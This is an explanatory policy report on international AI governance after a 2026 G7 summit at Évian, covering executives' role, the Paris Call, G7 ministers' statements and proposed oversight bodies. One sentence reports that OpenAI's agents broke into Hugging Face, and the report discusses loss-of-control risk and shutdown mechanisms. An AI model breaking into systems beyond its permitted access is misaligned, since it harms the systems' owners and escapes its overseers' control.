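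At Évian, G7 leaders held their first formal session with the heads of AI companies, and Altman, Amodei and Hassabis attended the same G7 summit for the first time. One guest was also in a dispute with one of the governments at the table, which was unusual. But leaders had met technology executives in a formal session before, and in 2011 the public learned more about what the executives wanted than it did at Évian.

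Executives soon joined national leaders in a more permanent body. On 2 July, President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, Marc Benioff of Salesforce and the head of the UN's telecommunications agency launched the AI for Good Global Commission. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state and senior figures from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Its priority is helping the 2.2 billion people still offline, a less contentious subject than control of frontier models.

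### The case for inviting them

Kirton defended the invitation the day before the lunch. He argued that no G7 leader was an expert on AI and that Anthropic's Mythos model had shocked them all by exposing weaknesses in their cyber defences. Bloomberg Law reported that the leaders wanted to learn about the latest technology and its dangers.

Company heads know things that outside experts do not, because they have seen their companies' unreleased models and know how much computing power the companies plan to use next. A government testing institute can brief its country's leader on the models it has examined, but many countries have no institute with that kind of access.

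A meeting also gives leaders a chance to question the people who run the companies. A prime minister could ask Amodei what Anthropic would do for foreign hospitals if another export order were issued. Executives would also find it harder to exaggerate in front of competitors. The format at Évian made poor use of this advantage because each speaker had so little time. The published accounts describe speeches and proposals but give little sign that anyone pressed an executive for an answer.

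Some promises also have little effect unless the companies agree to them. A company can decide next week to delay a release or let testers examine a model, while a parliament may need years to pass a law requiring either. But The Next Web reported that the lunch produced no binding commitments, so this remained an argument about what such a meeting could achieve.

Kirton also had a political argument. He thought the executives could tell Trump that the United States needed its friends' help to protect its networks and win the race with China. Trump might take this more seriously from American business leaders than from European politicians. Amodei's appeal to the leaders not to splinter was close to what Kirton had in mind. There is no evidence, however, that anything an executive said at lunch changed Trump's mind.

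### Commercial interests

Emerson Brooking, a think-tank researcher, told CNBC that the frontier labs "want to shape this debate before any binding rules exist". Companies can do this honestly and still distort the result. An executive who believes that biological weapons are the greatest danger will recommend tests for them, and may not think to mention monopoly pricing.

Anthropic and OpenAI had another interest in June because both were preparing to sell shares to the public, as Constantin noted. Investors valuing such a company have to guess which countries it will be able to serve and how much regulation will cost. Rules that guaranteed certified companies access to foreign markets could raise its value, while another sudden shutdown would lower it. A photograph with a president is also good publicity. Anthropic's shares began trading in November.

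A private meeting can also give attendees market-sensitive information. Lutnick, whose department controlled Anthropic's licence, attended the lunch, and even a hint about when the restrictions might end would have been valuable to anyone trading shares in AI companies. There is no evidence that anyone misused such information, but the public had no way to check.

Zuckerberg also had this conflict of interest at Deauville, since Facebook sold shares to the public a year later. But he was discussing rules for the internet in general, whereas Amodei's company had two products under a government order during the lunch.

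France's choice of guests offered some protection. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere had strong reasons to challenge the large American laboratories, and Mensch did warn against letting them own the standards. But competitors are much less likely to challenge one another where they share an interest, such as keeping down the cost of regulation or attracting public money for data centres.

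### Who was missing

The guest lists did not include any independent scientists, trade unions or consumer groups. Civil society can address the G7 through official engagement groups, which write recommendations before a summit. In its *Call to action on G7 Leaders to fight the polycrisis* (2026), for example, the youth group Y7 asked for an international framework to govern both civil and military uses of AI, but the leaders did not adopt one.

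Businesses have their own engagement group, the Business 7. Kirton explained that it normally presents leaders with written recommendations its members have negotiated in advance. Unlike other groups, the AI companies therefore had a private session in addition to the usual channel.

Children's safety was one of the main subjects of the lunch, but the leaders heard about it from companies whose products were part of the concern. WPTF reported that Brigitte Macron meanwhile took several leaders' spouses to a separate event, "Protecting Children in the Age of Artificial Intelligence".

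Some important companies were absent too. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies most of the advanced chips for AI, was not expected at the lunch and had opened a factory in Dallas the day before. Amazon, whose researchers made the discovery that triggered the shutdown, had no representative. The Chinese developers were also missing. Bitter thought this left open whether rules from such a meeting could be considered universally legitimate.

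The best evidence that these absences matter comes from the UN meeting on AI in Geneva in July. The organisers consulted governments and other groups for six months beforehand and received over 1,500 written submissions. According to Brookings, governments were the only group to put building up countries' AI capacity first, while most of the others put safety first. Manthorpe's sources said the laboratory heads at Évian barely mentioned jobs or inequality, which a trade union would almost certainly have raised.

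Defenders of the lunch could reply that voters chose most of the leaders in the room, and nobody elected the campaign groups. This is a good reason to leave the final decision to the leaders, but a weaker reason to let companies be the only outsiders who inform it.

The secrecy made it harder to judge how much influence the companies had, especially because the most complete company account came from OpenAI, which was promoting its own proposal.

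### Safeguards for another meeting

Mahli saw the new format as a practical adaptation but acknowledged that it raised "profound questions" about legitimacy and representation. Leaders could answer many of the objections by changing the format, without excluding the companies.

| Objection | Possible safeguard | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Executives have money at stake | They declare planned share sales, government contracts and pending licences | This reveals the conflict but does not remove it |
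| Companies may influence decisions in private | They give evidence, answer questions and leave before the leaders decide | Companies may offer less if they cannot negotiate |
| Nobody independent checks their claims | Scientists without company funding respond in the same session | Scientists may not have seen unreleased models |
| The public cannot see what they asked for | The host publishes written statements and a summary within days | Speakers may be less frank |
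| Promises are vague | Each company writes down what it will do and by when | Companies may promise only what they already planned |

The most useful change would be to treat the executives as expert witnesses. Parliamentary committees already do this when they question company heads in public and write their conclusions without them. Leaders would still hear what the companies knew, and the executives could still negotiate with officials. A host could publish the policies each company recommended but keep details of unpatched software flaws secret.

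Independent scientists would be fairly easy to find. The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 members from every UN region, and its leaders declined to make policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. Two or three members could comment on the laboratories' forecasts of how soon AI will surpass humans. To make time for this, the host could ask most of the companies to submit their views in writing and invite only a few to speak, including at least one competitor of the American laboratories.

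Publishing the companies' statements would cost almost nothing, and the e-G8 Forum and the Vatican have shown that it is practical. The host sets a summit's format, so the United States can decide whether to publish them when it takes over the presidency in 2027.

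## What governments built after the summit

Macron announced at Évian that ministers would meet in September to finalise his platform for cooperation among democracies. The G7 digital ministers met online on 20 October instead, and France, as chair, published a statement on the security of frontier models. Three weeks later Macron secured a broader declaration in Paris, but the United States did not sign it. By early December there was no public sign of a new international body to test frontier models.

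### The September meeting

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, spoke with his G7 counterparts on 22 September, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). These talks are the closest known match for the meeting Macron had promised. But the governments do not appear to have published an agenda or a joint text, and Solomon said the talks were about a Canadian idea, a "technology stability board", rather than Macron's platform.

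Japan's communications ministry later presented the October meeting as the follow-up to the May ministers' meeting and the Évian summit, so a formal ministerial meeting is unlikely to have taken place in between. The month's delay matters because the ministers did not finalise a platform in October either.

### The chair's statement of 20 October

The ministers discussed AI security and the protection of minors online. All seven G7 members took part, including the United States, along with the European Union and the OECD. The five partner countries joined only for the discussion on protecting minors, so India, which had pressed for access at Évian, took no part in the discussion of frontier models.

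Akinai (春夏冬, 2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, describes the statement in detail, using the Japanese ministry's provisional translation. France divided the risks into two groups. The first is cybersecurity problems and unintended model behaviour, which could lead to a loss of control. The second is deliberate misuse, in cyberattacks or in developing chemical, biological and radiological capabilities.

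In their May declaration, the G7 ministers had already mentioned misuse, design flaws and cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but not loss of control. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, which probably explains why loss of control was added later.

The ministers also discussed what developers could do before a model goes on the market and while people are using it. For a model like Fable 5, this might mean letting outside testers attack the safeguards before launch and fixing any jailbreak found later. The measures they discussed were optional, and Akinai mentions no minimum test and no level of danger at which a developer should hold a model back.

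France wrote that G7 members needed to coordinate how they identified risks and incidents and shared information about them. The dispute over Fable 5 had exposed the lack of such coordination in June. But nothing in Akinai's account suggests that members agreed on how quickly they would warn one another or which events would count as incidents.

For the practical work, France favoured organisations that already exist:

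- the members' own national institutions
- the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government testing institutes
- the international and European standards organisations
- the OECD's working party on AI governance
- the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework

These organisations could start at once, with developers and independent experts cooperating voluntarily. Akinai adds that a new body would have begun with a dispute over its design and leadership. However, most of the organisations on the list can improve tests but have no power to make a company hand over a model, so a developer can still decline to be tested.

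### Why a chair's statement is weaker than a declaration

G7 members issue a joint declaration together, and each has to accept every sentence. In the May text, which begins "We, the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers", the ministers promised to "initiate discussions" on comparing methods of risk assessment. A chair's statement is the host's own account of a meeting. Other governments may see a draft and ask for changes, but they do not adopt the statement as their own promise.

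In October, France reported that ministers had discussed measures and had been able to consider options. It attributed to the French presidency alone the view that frontier models cross borders and that their risks are therefore global. Other governments could therefore disagree publicly without breaking a commitment.

Hosts use this form when members cannot agree on a text or have no time to negotiate one. An online meeting leaves little time, but disagreement is at least as plausible a reason, because Washington had spent September arguing against new international bodies for AI. The weaker form did let France record the idea of a dedicated high-level group, which a single objection could have removed from a joint text.

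### The four existing channels

The high-level group would help the parts of the G7 work together, especially during a serious and fast-moving event involving frontier models. France presented it as one of several options, and the ministers did not decide to create it. The need for it is clear from a footnote to the statement, which lists four existing channels. The last column below is an inference from the kind of officials involved.

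| Channel | Who takes part | Likely contribution in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Digital and Technology Working Group | Digital ministries | Contact with developers, knowledge of how they test models |
| Cybersecurity Working Group | National cybersecurity agencies | Details of a flaw and how to repair it |
| Cyber Expert Group | Finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors | Which banks and payment systems are exposed |
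| Ise-Shima Cyber Group | Foreign ministries | Relations with any state behind an attack |

Suppose a new model finds a flaw in payment software that banks in five G7 countries use, and criminals learn of it the same day. Cybersecurity agencies know how to repair the software but may not know which banks run it. Bank supervisors, who know the banks, have no contact with the model's developer. If the criminals work for a foreign government, diplomats have to decide how to respond. These groups all need the same facts within hours, but they answer to different ministers and meet on their own schedules.

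Secrecy makes this harder. Some cybersecurity agencies belong to intelligence services, and supervisors often have a legal duty to keep information about individual banks confidential. An official may therefore be allowed to warn a foreign counterpart in the same channel but not a colleague in another ministry at home. The G7 also has no permanent secretariat to pass messages along, and each new presidency can arrange the channels differently.

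A high-level group would address part of the problem by giving each government one senior person to call. It would work only if those people had authority over several ministries. Akinai makes this point about Japan, which would need to settle arrangements among its own ministries before it could take part effectively. The group would also depend on the United States, which takes over the G7 presidency in 2027 and could choose not to use it.

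### The Paris Call

Macron came closer to his platform on 9 November, when he brought together about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, most of them by video. The resulting declaration, published in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), cites the "G7 Evian AI meeting" among the efforts that led to it. It was the first text after the lunch in which governments and frontier developers made commitments together.

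The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, so that people could compare them. They also promised to hold developers to safety standards that national authorities had set or recognised, and to share information about serious incidents, with protected channels for whistleblowers.

The developers made the most concrete promise, agreeing to build mechanisms to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". This covers the period before public release, when the summer's incidents occurred. They also acknowledged the danger of people stripping the safeguards from open-weight models, but did not promise a particular remedy.

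Other passages are much looser. Developers support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". On incidents, the signatories see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the text set no shared limits on risk and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought it was too weak. A shared limit would let developers know in advance which results should stop a release. Without one, two governments could reach opposite decisions from the same published test.

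The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. By the next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Britain's signature matters because its AI Security Institute already tests frontier models.

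Four of the seven G7 members signed. Germany, Italy and the United States did not, nor did the European Union. EU law does not explain why Germany and Italy stayed out, since it applies equally to France, Finland and the Netherlands, which all signed. Bahrain also signed, so the signatories were not the group of democracies Macron had described in June.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed, as did several smaller companies from the lunch, including Mistral, Cohere and Synthesia. Google and Meta did not. Two of the three frontier laboratories from Évian are therefore committed to some form of outside evaluation. The US government, which has the most power over them, did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, according to Stanciuc.

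The Paris Call does not address the complaint that dominated Évian. The signatories want advanced AI to be "widely available to all", but none of the commitments would give an ally notice before Washington cut off its access to a model, or restore that access afterwards.

### The technology stability board

Carney had compared Altman's proposed forum to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among governments. In mid-September he said that a similar global body for technology would make sense. Solomon then gave the clearest description of its work, saying the board would evaluate AI models before release to make sure they suited their purpose, according to La Presse Canadienne's *Le G7 travaille à mettre en place un organisme* (2026).

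Solomon's board would go well beyond the financial model, which leaves national authorities to inspect the banks. It would examine the products itself, so it would need technical staff, secure computers and access to unreleased models. Neither news report mentions a power to block a release, so the board's findings might only have been advice.

The test Solomon described also needs more work. A model sold to security teams suits its purpose if it finds flaws and writes working exploits, but those are the abilities that alarmed Washington. The Canadian idea leaves open who would decide how much danger is acceptable.

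Even so, the board would share the main advantage of Altman's forum, because countries that cannot test a frontier model themselves would get the same evidence as those that can.

Canada was the only government to support the board clearly in public. Britain's position was close in some respects. It renewed its AI security partnership with Canada on 13 October, during a visit by Solomon to London (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026)). Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported that after the Paris meeting Britain wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. But a government can support common standards without seeing a need for a new institution to apply them. Akinai's account of the October statement does not mention the Canadian board, and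 France's preference for existing organisations counts against the board.

The main obstacle was the United States, which chaired the G20 in 2026. On 1 September a White House official said Washington would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Howard Lutnick, who had sent the 12 June directive, co-hosted the two-day meeting that opened in North Carolina that day. Altman was due to attend in person. Canada signalled it would argue for balancing innovation and public safety.

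The American position is defensible. A new board could take years to agree on its members and rules, while government testing institutes are already at work. Sharing test details with China would also be risky. Washington preferred to rely on company controls and private auditors, as in the White House accord it signed with developers on 29 September.

These arguments support a small or limited board as much as they support having none. They are also hard to reconcile with the June 12 directive, which Washington issued alone although it affected users worldwide. Stan notes that the G20 cannot compel anyone, but national governments cite its language when they act at home. A sentence against new oversight bodies could therefore discourage a board even though it would not forbid one.

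Solomon also raised the subject with other G20 countries on 18 September, and Carney continued to press for international rules. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen two months later, a day after meeting Xi Jinping, Carney called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" (Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'* (2026)). EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) reported that Carney and Xi agreed to strengthen cooperation but that the Canadian summary gave no mechanism or timetable. It also cited an AFP report that Carney had proposed methods of monitoring AI and sharing lessons from incidents, which would be easier to agree on than testing before release.

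In early December the board was still a proposal. The G20 leaders had not yet met in Miami, where the American position made an endorsement unlikely. Britain's plan for 2027 offers a better opportunity, provided the next G20 text does not rule it out first.

### Finance ministers, central banks and cyber experts

As of early December, the G7 finance ministers, central bank governors and Cyber Expert Group do not appear to have published any response to the leaders' June requests.

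The clearest public warning came from Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England and one of the central bankers the leaders had addressed. He was writing to the larger G20 as chair of the Financial Stability Board. In Bailey (2026), *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, dated 31 August, he cautioned about frontier AI and said markets remained vulnerable to a disorderly fall. He told the ministers that the risks "will not respect national borders", as Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*. According to Stan, Bailey also called AI-driven cyber risk the most immediate threat to financial stability.

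Bailey set out the Financial Stability Board's work on AI in October, as Basar (2026) reported in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*. This shows that senior financial officials were taking frontier models seriously, but it is weak evidence that the G7 request made a difference, because the board's ordinary job is to monitor threats to financial stability.

The Cyber Expert Group had also been working on AI before Évian. In a statement HM Treasury (2025) published eight months earlier, the group encouraged authorities to monitor developments, work with companies and universities, and deal with new cyber risks early. The leaders' request in June added little. To show progress, the group would need to go further, for example by agreeing how a supervisor in Tokyo should warn one in Rome about a flaw that a model has found.

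The cybersecurity agencies have a similar record. A G7 cybersecurity text from June, published by Cybersecitalia (2026), called for a shared understanding of the risks both from and to advanced AI. Attackers use language models and also target AI systems by corrupting the models or stealing sensitive data. The text recommended tools such as a standard list of an AI system's components, so that users can check for faulty ones. It probably reflects work done before the summit, since it dates from the same month.

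These groups may have done work they have not disclosed. Officials who exchange details of unrepaired flaws have good reason to keep them secret. But they could publish whether an exchange exists, how often they have used it and how long a warning takes to reach the other members. None of this would help an attacker, and without it outsiders cannot tell whether the groups are working confidentially or have only put the subject on an agenda.

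### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The Hiroshima AI Process's reporting framework began operating in February 2025. Developers explain in writing how they follow the process's voluntary code of conduct, and the OECD publishes their answers. Nineteen organisations took part in the first round, in April 2025. Thirty-one had published answers under a revised version, Reporting Framework 2.0, as of 2 October 2026.

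That is an increase of 12, or 63%, in about 18 months. Évian cannot account for all of it, because the ministers were already praising "significantly broader private sector engagement" in May. The number of Japanese companies stayed at seven, so the net growth came from other countries. Political support was wider than company participation, with 69 countries and the European Union in the Friends Group by August. Its members support the aims of the process without reporting on models themselves.

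A hospital choosing a supplier can use the reports to see whether a company describes outside testing, and researchers can use them to compare how developers assess the same danger. Journalists, customers and employees can check a company's public answers against what it later does. Smaller firms can afford to report, and governments can ask for reports without passing a law.

The limits arise because companies report on themselves. Two developers could both write that outsiders attack their models before release, even if one gives testers 1,000 hours and the other an afternoon. A better questionnaire could ask for the hours, but someone independent would still have to check the answer. A company can also leave out an embarrassing result or decline to report at all, so the total of 31 participants doesn't show how much of the risk they account for.

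With Fable 5, for example, Anthropic could have truthfully reported all its safeguards and outside tests before the launch without revealing the weakness that Amazon's researchers found within days. A periodic report also could not have helped officials decide on 12 June whether to act.

Japan's communications minister, Hisayuki Fujii, told his colleagues in October that the Hiroshima process had to respond nimbly to new risks. A practical way to do this would be for government institutes to test a sample of the safeguards that companies describe in their reports. The OECD could then publish whether the results matched the reports. This might make companies less willing to volunteer, which is one reason the framework may continue to provide information without verifying it.

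### The June promises and what followed

The table includes Macron's announcements and the trusted partners scheme, although the leaders did not adopt either in writing.

| June promise or plan | Action by early December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finance ministers and central bank governors discuss AI further | No published G7 result; Bailey warned the wider G20 | MLex for the request; Bailey for the warning |
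| Cyber Expert Group shares information and identifies good practice | No published result | techpartner.news for the request; HM Treasury for the group's earlier work |
| More dialogue between cybersecurity agencies and existing G7 groups | Ministers considered a high-level group to link the channels, but did not create it | Akinai |
| Ministers assess progress on children's safety by the end of 2026 | Discussed on 20 October; France proposed an international platform for research on online risks; no published assessment yet | Akinai |
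| Macron: ministers meet in September to finalise cooperation | Talks on 22 September, with no published text; formal online meeting on 20 October | BNN Bloomberg; Akinai |
| Macron: democracies set common standards and share lessons | Nine governments promised a common framework in Paris, without the United States | Government of the Netherlands |
| Trusted partners scheme, discussed only | No public record of its adoption | techpartner.news for the June talks |
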